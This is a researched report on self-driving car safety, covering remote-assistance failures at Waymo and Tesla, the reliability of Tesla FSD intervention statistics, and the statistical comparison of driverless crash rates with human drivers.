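The best-documented case of a helper's mistake is the school-bus passing on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

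The Waymo then sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. But the helper's answer almost certainly contributed, because the car had stopped and sent a sensible question, and it moved only after the wrong reply.

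Markey's office wondered whether the helper lacked an American driving licence or was looking at images delayed in transmission. Waymo's helpers in the Philippines hold local licences, but this helper was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff. Delay is an unlikely explanation, since the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

The case shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their cars will reject unsafe advice. If a helper suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But the car in this case asked for help because it could not tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman gives the example of a car that can't tell whether a traffic light is red and receives the wrong colour from a helper.

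Companies try to prevent such mistakes through training, drug tests and limits on fatigue. May Mobility gives its helpers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo suspends a helper's certification after a mistake until the person has retrained. These measures should make mistakes rarer, but they don't stop a car from acting on one. For a school bus, Waymo could require a second helper to confirm a "no", since a mistaken "yes" would only make the car wait briefly. Two people looking at the same poor image might still make the same mistake.

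### The San Francisco power cut

A remote helper's correct answer is of little use if it comes too late. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

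According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at junctions with dead signals until a helper replied, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

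Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so dark signals did not cause all of these stops.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which fits Waymo's remaining 4%. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

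Waymo at first withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, because Waymo could have staffed for a surge or suspended service earlier. But according to its filing, Waymo had also chosen to make the cars wait for an answer. This is hard to reconcile with its statement to Markey a few weeks later that helpers merely offer advice. Even if the software does all the steering, a car that won't cross a junction without an answer depends on the person who gives it.

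The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and didn't mention lost connections in its account to the commission. A longer outage could cause a backlog and lost connections at the same time. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

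Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. In a flood or an earthquake, cars would need help with different problems. Missy Cummings said the stoppage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey later asked NHTSA to investigate the practice.

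### How many helpers does a surge require?

Suppose that a tenth of a 1,000-car fleet asks for help within five minutes, and that each request takes a helper one minute. The minimum number of helpers is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per request:

20 requests per minute × 1 minute = 20 helpers

Twenty helpers are enough only if requests arrive at a perfectly steady rate. If all 100 cars asked at once, the last ones would wait four minutes for a helper, and 60 cars would stand still for more than two minutes. It would take 100 helpers to answer everyone immediately.

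Real requests would arrive irregularly. If they came at random moments, averaging 20 a minute, and took varying times that averaged one minute, then by a standard queueing formula about one in five cars would have to wait with 25 helpers, and about one in 40 with 30 helpers.

At Waymo's ratio in February 2026, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 23 helpers on duty. If ordinary requests occupied 11 of them, the other 12 would need more than eight minutes to handle the extra 100 requests. During a long power cut, cars also keep reaching more junctions where the traffic lights are out. If another 100 cars asked for help every five minutes, the backlog would grow by 40 requests each time, until the company took cars off the road or most of the fleet was waiting.

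The actual surge may have been worse than this example. If Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty in December, as it did in February, there was one for every 12 cars that drove in the affected area, although the same helpers also served other cities, and a backlog still formed. Halving either the number of requests or the time each takes would halve the minimum staff, so reducing how often the cars request help may be cheaper than keeping dozens of people ready for a rare emergency.

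### Crashes under remote control

Tesla gives its helpers more authority than other companies do, and some have crashed cars they were driving remotely. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reports one minor injury. In January 2026 another operator took over a stopped car and drove it straight into a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to the crash narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

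The public learned of the operators' role only in May 2026, because Tesla had asked regulators to redact the narratives. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash in July, in Houston. It was the first for which Tesla listed a remote driver in the form's data field.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blogger's analysis of NHTSA data, puts the total at five by late November. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Asking for help was probably right in those cases, but the operator then drove into something. Perhaps the operators had a poor view of what was close to the car, though the public narratives don't explain the errors.

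The five crashes make up more than a tenth of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counts since July 2025. Remote operators presumably drive a far smaller share of the miles, since Tesla describes their driving as rare and brief. They may therefore crash much more often per mile than the software does, but they also take over in the most awkward places. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without knowing how many remote drives ended safely.

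The 10 mph limit probably reduced the damage, because a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. Tesla also says it checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting remote commands, but those checks did not keep the cars away from the fence or the barricade.

Motorhead found no crashes that happened while a remote helper was driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is unsurprising because neither company lets its helpers drive in normal service. If a helper's bad advice led to a crash, the report would list the software as the driver, and readers would learn of the advice only if the company described it.

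## How far are intervention rates from human crash rates?

The driver of a supervised car can brake or steer at once, so many of the software's mistakes end in an intervention instead of a crash. Because interventions are much more common than crashes, they can show sooner whether a system is improving. Volunteers testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving have recorded between a few hundred and a few thousand miles per critical intervention, meaning one that a driver makes to avoid a crash or another unsafe act. American drivers cover about 500,000 miles per police-reported crash. The ratio of these numbers does not show how safe the software would be unsupervised, because nobody knows what share of the interventions prevented a crash.

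### How often do people crash?

Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles in 2023. NHTSA's national figures for that year, rounded, give these rates:

| Event | Number in 2023 | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6.1 million | 530,000 |
| Police-reported crash with an injury | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Death | 40,900 | 79 million |

A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would need about 40 years to cover 500,000 miles.

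NHTSA has estimated that people do not report to the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone. Including these, there are roughly 13.5 million crashes a year, or one per 240,000 miles. A crash involves nearly two vehicles on average, so a typical car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. This per-vehicle rate is a fairer benchmark for a self-driving fleet, which has to count every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it.

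Tesla's national average for major collisions is one per 660,000 miles, based on an estimate of nearly 5 million collisions over 3.3 trillion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). This rate is oddly high, because it makes major collisions almost as common as all police-reported crashes, most of which injure nobody. Tesla may be counting vehicles instead of crashes, or it may define a major collision more loosely for other makes than for its own cars, which would make its own cars look safer by comparison.

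According to the same figures, even Teslas driven manually without active safety features such as automatic braking have a major collision only about once every 855,000 miles. Software that only matched the average American driver would therefore make many Tesla owners less safe.

### What do California's disengagement reports measure?

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement counts if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Waymo reported 21 in about 629,000 miles in 2020, or one per 30,000 miles. In 2021 it reported 292 in about 2.3 million miles, or one per 8,000.

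Waymo's intervention rate rose almost fourfold in a year, probably largely because the company was expanding its testing in San Francisco. A mile of driving there brings more cyclists, double-parked vans and awkward junctions than a mile in the suburbs. A company can also lower its average intervention rate by testing on easier roads.

The companies also decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious test driver who brakes early may produce more disengagements than one who waits to see what the car does, even with identical software. The reports cover only testing, so they omit supervised systems in customers' cars, such as Full Self-Driving, and commercial driverless rides, which have nobody at the wheel to take over. As a company succeeds and moves more of its driving into commercial service, its best miles can therefore drop out of the reports.

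Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, combine the filings from 2020 to 2023 with national crash reports and conclude that perception and classification errors are the main technical failures. That may be right, but companies describe the causes in their own words, and Waymo's recalls include several cases in which the car detected the hazard and then responded wrongly. The paper also calculates a yearly rate of improvement from the data, which is risky because moving to another city can change the figure fourfold.

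Waymo evidently relied on more than its disengagement rate when deciding to remove its safety drivers. It began carrying its own employees without a driver in San Francisco in 2022, after a year in which it reported one disengagement per 8,000 miles. Critics of Tesla nevertheless often use Waymo's 30,000 miles as a benchmark, on the grounds that Waymo did not remove its safety drivers until it had reached that level.

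### The volunteer count of Tesla's interventions

*'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Tesla has its own data on interventions but Musk refuses to share them. The best public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez, one of the first customers to test the software. Volunteers log problems on the car's touchscreen while they drive and upload them later. The site recognizes its top contributors each week. A Volkswagen executive has praised the tracker as a benchmark, and Musk has cited it.

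The FSD Community Tracker classifies takeovers by their reason. A takeover is critical if the driver acted to prevent an accident or other unsafe driving, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane, merged badly or drove discourteously. Lightly tapping the accelerator does not count as a takeover, but pressing it hard to avoid being rear-ended after the car brakes for no reason does.

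In July 2025, the tracker showed about one critical intervention per 340 miles for version 13.2.9, on city streets and highways combined. Tesla had started its robotaxi service in Austin nearly a month earlier, with safety monitors on board. Hetzner describes one ride there in which the car did not respond to an approaching train at a railway crossing, and the monitor had to stop the car.

Six months earlier, Musk had praised the same tracker as evidence of exponential progress. Fortune (2025) reports that highway miles per critical intervention had risen more than eightfold, from 85 with builds of version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2. The tracker's later averages for all roads were 273 miles for 12.5 and 444 for 13.2, only 1.6 times as many. Part of the difference comes from the type of road. A new version also starts with few miles and few drivers, so its first figures can easily be much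 too high or too low.

### Why did the figure reach 4,109 miles and then collapse?

The tracker's figure jumped even more with version 14.1, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025. It peaked at 4,109 city miles per critical intervention, then fell to 809 after version 14.2 arrived. Some of Tesla's critics took the drop as proof that the software had become much worse.

Small samples explain much of this. In late October, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported about 732 miles between critical interventions for version 14, based on a little over 4,000 miles of driving, or about six interventions. If interventions happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 340 to 2,000 miles. The data could not yet show that version 14 was better than version 13.

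At the peak, the tracker's average for 14.1 on all roads was 9,263 miles per critical intervention. An average that high can come from very few interventions. For example, if the volunteers had driven 18,526 miles with two critical interventions, a third would have cut the average to 6,175 miles without any change in the software.

The share of drives with a critical intervention rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% for version 14.1 to 1.1% for 14.2, which is about as large as the drop in miles. The change is harder to notice on the tracker because it reports the share of drives without a critical intervention, which fell only from 99.8% to 98.9%.

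Those percentages leave out volunteers who had driven less than 50 miles. With everyone included, the share of drives with a critical intervention rose only from 0.6% for 14.1 to 1.1% for 14.2. Most of the apparent sharp decline in performance therefore depends on whether the tracker counts a few low-mileage volunteers, which is a good reason to distrust the peak.

The drivers had changed too. Tesla released 14.1 to a limited early group, while 14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars in North America. New users take the software onto different roads and may be quicker to take over. An ideal comparison would follow the same drivers across versions. The tracker has usable data for both version 13 and version 14 from 17 volunteers, 12 of whom did as well or better with 14. This is some evidence that 14 improved on 13, but it doesn't show whether performance changed between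 14.1 and 14.2. The comparison also leaves out drivers who had no critical interventions on one of the versions, and those drivers may have seen the greatest improvement.

The tracker's figures also depend on what each volunteer considers critical. With version 14.3, the share of drives without any takeover fell from 83.1% to 64.5%, after testers complained of needless braking, wrong turns and hesitation at crosswalks. The share with a critical intervention stayed at about 1%, so for each of those drives there were about 34 with only lesser interventions. If volunteers had judged 3% of those 34 to be critical, the critical rate would have doubled. When the car brakes for no reason and the driver accelerates in response, the driver has to guess whether the vehicle behind would otherwise have hit the car, so two reasonable people may classify the same event differently.

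Later figures, based on more driving, are steadier. Versions 14.2 and 14.3 averaged 1,642 and 1,750 miles on all roads, and the average for version 14 as a whole was about 1,950 miles in June 2026. That is several times better than version 13 but less than a quarter of the peak.

### Where does the 25,000-mile claim come from?

*Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), an article by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, states that on 10 August Tesla highlighted a figure of "over 25,000 miles between driver interventions". The only source it lists is a post on X about Tesla's total mileage. Tesla does not appear to have publicly stated such an average for its fleet.

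The most likely explanation is that somebody mistook one driver's personal record for an average. On the same day, Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026) reported that a Tesla owner, David Moss, had driven more than 25,000 miles in a row without an intervention. Tesla's software has displayed such streaks since version 14.2. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* reported that Moss had passed 10,000 miles in December 2025 and 20,000 later. Tesla promoted his driving as a demonstration of the system's reliability in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026).

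The tracker's data make an average of 25,000 miles very implausible. Version 14.3 had one critical intervention per 1,750 miles, and about 1% of drives included one, which implies that the average drive was around 17 miles long. More than a third of drives included some kind of takeover, so drivers would have taken over at least once every 50 miles or so.

A record streak is also a poor guide to the average because it is the best result among very many drivers. Suppose the true average were one intervention per 3,000 miles and 10,000 owners each drove 25,000 miles. About two of them would be expected to finish without an intervention, purely by luck.

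Moss's streak probably depended on his own choices as well as luck, since the driver decides when to take over. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes a video of his car driving over a large pothole and then past a do-not-enter sign to park. Many drivers would have intervened. Others have found ways to take control without ending a streak, such as unbuckling the seat belt so that the car pulls over, or pressing the park button while moving, which some owners say they have done at highway speed. Still, 25,000 miles is a remarkable distance for software that needed help every few hundred miles a year earlier. It shows what the system can do on one patient driver's routes, but it doesn't establish an intervention rate for all drivers.

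### How do interventions translate into crashes?

Let *M* be the average distance between critical interventions and *q* the fraction of them that would have become crashes if nobody had taken over. Leaving aside crashes that happen despite supervision, the unsupervised car would crash on average once every

*M*/*q*

miles. If *M* is 1,000 miles and one critical intervention in ten prevents a crash, the car would crash every 10,000 miles without its driver. To match a human who crashes once per 500,000 miles, *q* must be no larger than *M*/500,000.

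| Figure for Full Self-Driving | Miles per critical intervention | Largest *q* that matches human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Version 13.2.9, July 2025 | 340 | 1 in 1,470 |
| Version 14.2, city streets | 809 | 1 in 620 |
| Version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 1 in 260 |
| Version 14.1 at its peak, city streets | 4,109 | 1 in 120 |
| The unconfirmed claim of August 2026 | 25,000 | 1 in 20 |

At 809 miles per critical intervention, the software would match human drivers only if no more than one in 620 of those interventions was needed to prevent a crash. The last row favors Tesla because it treats the 25,000 miles as an average and assumes that every intervention was critical. The comparison makes the city figures look slightly worse than they should, because people also crash more often per mile in cities than on highways.

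Many critical interventions probably do not prevent a crash. For example, a car that runs a red light at three in the morning will usually cross an empty junction. Others almost certainly do, such as when a car fails to stop for a train. If a tenth of critical interventions involve an immediate danger with a 50% chance of a crash, and the rest carry a 1% chance, then *q* is 0.059, or about 1 in 17. At 1,950 miles per critical intervention, the unsupervised car would crash about every 33,000 miles, about 15 times as often as a human driver. These percentages are guesses, but *q* would have to be far lower for version 14 to match human drivers.

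In the Electrek article, Fred Lambert suggested that Tesla would need closer to 10,000 miles between critical interventions before it could allow unsupervised driving, and probably only in limited areas at limited speeds. That rate would match human drivers if no more than 1 in 50 critical interventions prevented a crash. The 10,000-mile figure seems a reasonable guess for slow driving in easy places, but too low for a car meant to go everywhere.

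### What about crashes that supervision does not prevent?

Drivers sometimes react too late or not at all. Those crashes would also happen without supervision, so they belong in the total. If a supervised car crashes once every *S* miles, the distance *D* between crashes without supervision is given by

1/*D* = *q*/*M* + 1/*S*

Both crash rates must use the same definition of a crash. Tesla does not appear to publish a supervised rate for all police-reported crashes, but Electrek reports Tesla's rate for major collisions as one per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. At 1,950 miles per critical intervention, the software would match that average if no more than 1 in 390 critical interventions prevented a major collision. Leaving out the supervised crashes would change that limit only modestly, to 1 in 340.

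Supervised crashes matter more against a stricter benchmark. Drive Tesla Canada reports one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. If the software had to match that rate, supervised crashes alone would account for two-fifths of the permitted total, and the limit on *q* would be about 1 in 1,900.

Waymo reported that its cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts in about 6.1 million miles of early driving in Arizona, almost all of it with trained drivers on board. In simulations of what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, it found another 29. So even professional drivers did not prevent 18 of the 47 contacts, though other road users caused many of them and none was severe. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, mostly with safety monitors on board, had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one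 per 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026).

The number of crashes involving Tesla's supervised driving systems is no longer small. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. For January to September, Motorhead counts 950 in which an airbag deployed, 414 of them away from highways. Both totals come from NHTSA data and include Autopilot as well as Full Self-Driving. They don't show who was at fault, and they include crashes in which another driver hit the Tesla from behind.

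The supervised crash rate can't be used to estimate *q*, because *q* depends on the collisions that drivers prevented, and the crash rate includes only those they failed to prevent. Dividing 5.3 million miles by 1,950 gives about 2,700 critical interventions for each major collision, but this doesn't mean that only one critical intervention in 2,700 prevents a collision. If drivers became perfect, the collisions caused by the software would disappear from the record, and the same calculation would make its errors look almost harmless.

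### Why is *q* so hard to measure?

Once a driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the car would have done next. It might have braked by itself half a second later, or a pedestrian or another driver might have moved out of the way. Attentive drivers also tend to act before the outcome is clear, so their interventions provide less information about the danger than the fewer interventions of careless drivers.

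Engineers can replay the seconds before a takeover in simulation and let the software keep driving, as Waymo did in Arizona. The resulting estimate of *q* is too low if the simulated drivers always brake in time, and too high if they never react. The simulation must also reproduce what the sensors would have recorded along a path the car never took. Tesla has the recordings to attempt this on a large scale, but no public estimate of *q* for Full Self-Driving seems to exist.

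In *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, Tesla describes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test involved a particular feature, such as a crosswalk or a traffic light. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, although the cars failed 1.1% of 6,974 roundabout tests, or about 77. This is encouraging because it suggests that many errors are harmless. But Tesla chose the routes in advance, so the tests provide little evidence about situations that nobody anticipated, where errors may be much more dangerous than at a roundabout.

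According to the same document, supervised cars have low collision rates partly because the driver can take over, and the system's safety should not be judged solely on how well the software carries out manoeuvres. Tesla adds that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. If owners switch the software off in heavy rain, those harder miles count as human driving.

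The value of *q* can also change between versions. If engineers first remove frequent but mostly harmless errors, the remaining interventions will be rarer and, on average, more serious. If *M* rises from 500 to 2,000 miles while *q* rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25, the distance per crash stays at 50,000 miles, even though the intervention rate has improved fourfold. If the engineers remove the dangerous errors first, the crash rate will improve faster than the intervention rate. Readers cannot tell from an intervention count alone which of these has happened.

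### How fast are the rates improving?

The tracker's average for version 10.12.2, an early version from 2022, was 128 miles per critical intervention. By June 2026, version 14 averaged 1,950 miles, about 15 times as far. That is roughly one doubling a year, but progress was uneven. Versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4 averaged 208 and 209 miles, even though Tesla had rebuilt the software as an end-to-end system between them. The average rose to 395 miles with version 13.2.9 and passed 1,000 during version 14.

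METR, a research group that measures how quickly AI systems improve at longer tasks, included Tesla's driving software in a 2025 comparison of several fields and found slower progress in driving than in software engineering or mathematics. The comparison predates version 14 and used the same kind of volunteer data.

If the distance kept doubling every year from 1,950 miles in mid-2026, the date of parity would depend heavily on *q*:

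| Share of critical interventions that would have become crashes | Miles per critical intervention needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 2027 |
| 1 in 20 | 25,000 | 2030 |
| 1 in 5 | 100,000 | 2032 |

This table leaves out the crashes that supervision fails to prevent, and it holds *q* constant. The trend is estimated from about six versions, with different drivers and different cars, so the dates would be uncertain by years even if the trend were steady. The doubling also may not continue, particularly once the common errors are gone.

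Supervised crash records have not improved nearly as fast. According to EVMagz, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per about 7 million a year earlier. Motorhead found that crashes with a deployed airbag rose 186% off highways and 160% on highways in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, and argues that these crashes grew faster than the miles driven.

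Some of that increase reflects more driving. Electrek reports that the fleet went from about 14 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving at the start of 2026 to 29 million by late April, and Basenor puts the figure at roughly 35 million in August. According to Motorhead, the share of miles driven on city streets, which are harder, also grew from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Drivers may also be paying less attention as they have to take over less often. Having to take over every 50 miles regularly reminds a driver to watch the road, but a driver who has gone 5,000 miles without a serious problem may be looking elsewhere when the next one comes.

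## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers, and how many miles does it take to know?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers. The company's own figures and a July 2026 study from the insurers' institute IIHS both support this, although they count crashes differently. Tesla's driverless taxis have covered only about 1% of Waymo's distance, which is enough to learn something about injuries. Neither fleet has driven far enough to show how its fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

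### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a single crash of some kind. Its true crash rate, *λ* per mile, is probably low, but it need not be zero. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − *λ*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *λ*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*λn*) when *λ* is small. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

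*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *λ* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fleet with no injury crashes in 3 million miles has, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at most one per million miles. By the same reasoning, a car must stop for a painted wall 59 times in a row to show that it fails less than 5% of the time. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the fleet has one injury crash, and to about 7.8 if it has three.

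In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to deaths. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3/*n* equals that rate when *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at that rate they would take less than 16 months.

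A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the test of driving that far without a death 19 times out of 20. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74% chance of passing. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

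Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to know whether driverless cars have fewer of them. The first three human rates in this table come from Waymo, for the areas where it operates. The last comes from data that the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) collected on human drivers in four urban areas.

| Crash type | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
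|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million |

The distance needed to judge deaths is about half of RAND's estimate because the IIHS study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile than city streets.

According to Understanding Robots, the public would like to know that a system is safe before companies deploy it widely, but only wide deployment produces enough miles to find out. Tens of millions of miles on a private track would not help much, since public roads are far less predictable.

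### What happens after an update or in a new city?

The rule assumes a constant crash rate, but a software update can change that rate. Strictly speaking, the count of miles then restarts. At 4 million miles a week, a new Waymo release could pass the injury test in a day and a half, if nobody got hurt, and the serious-injury test in less than four weeks. The test for fatal crashes would take about eight months, and a company that regularly improves its software will have replaced the release long before then.

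Waymo avoids this problem by adding up the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that research on automatic braking also pools different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a fair way to estimate the fleet's record so far, and recent software counts most because more than half of the miles date from after September 2025. But a bad release can leave the pooled figure almost unchanged. If Waymo's cars had injury crashes at ten times their usual rate for two weeks, or 8 million miles, they would be considerably more dangerous than human drivers during that time, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 77%.

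Waymo's engineers would notice a tenfold rise in injuries within days, but a software release that doubled the risk of death might be replaced before anyone could detect the increase. The company therefore approves each release based on its safety case, a structured argument backed by tests and simulation, and uses the crash record as a later check.

When a company expands to a new city, some of the evidence also has to be collected again. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta in its analysis for the first time in June, and the company's cars had driven 8.6 million miles there by the end of that month. They had no crashes with serious injuries, which the company's results list as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none. The evidence is much stronger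 for crashes with injuries of any kind, since Waymo's cars had about seven, compared with 56 expected for human drivers. For serious injuries in Atlanta, the best evidence is still Waymo's record in other cities, which applies only to the extent that Atlanta's streets are similar.

### What does Waymo report?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

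| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. The estimate has been fairly stable. It was 91% after 127 million miles, according to Fortune, and 94% after 220 million.

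Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Constant monitoring of the road can keep a car from running a red light, but it can do less to stop a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind.

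### How is the human benchmark matched?

Human drivers crash more often in some places than in others, and companies and police record different things. Waymo's researchers have published papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* on a method meant to correct for both.

The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and traffic counts from the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The human and Waymo rates are both per vehicle, because counting each human crash only once would make the human rate look more than 40% lower.

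The researchers then adjust for where in a county the cars drive. They divide the map into small cells and weight each cell's human crash rate, *r*, by the share *w* of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Suppose human drivers in a county have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with that same mix would average five. A Waymo rate of three would equal the county average but be 40% lower than the human rate on the same mix of streets.

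The last adjustment is for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

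Some differences remain. The traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though its own research found that crash rates are higher late at night. None of its main cities gets much snow. The national figure of 32% may be wrong for a particular city.

### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues avoided the under-reporting estimate by asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each robotaxi crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors.

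The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, such as a parking gate touching the car. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 were possibly serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

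For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo's cars and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Both rates are about 2.5 times lower than Waymo's own figures, because the study left out minor incidents and did not correct for unreported ones. The two methods still give almost the same percentage reduction, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one choice of benchmark.

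The judgement about each crash was subjective. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled cases where no two agreed by discussion. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they had rejected. They also counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis, which probably makes the estimate cautious.

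The study's analysis is independent, but its data came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. Two of the researchers had also earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. A company could mislead both studies by hiding crashes, and Cruise was not fully truthful with regulators in 2023. But hiding an injury crash would be risky, because other drivers, passengers, police and insurers usually learn of it too.

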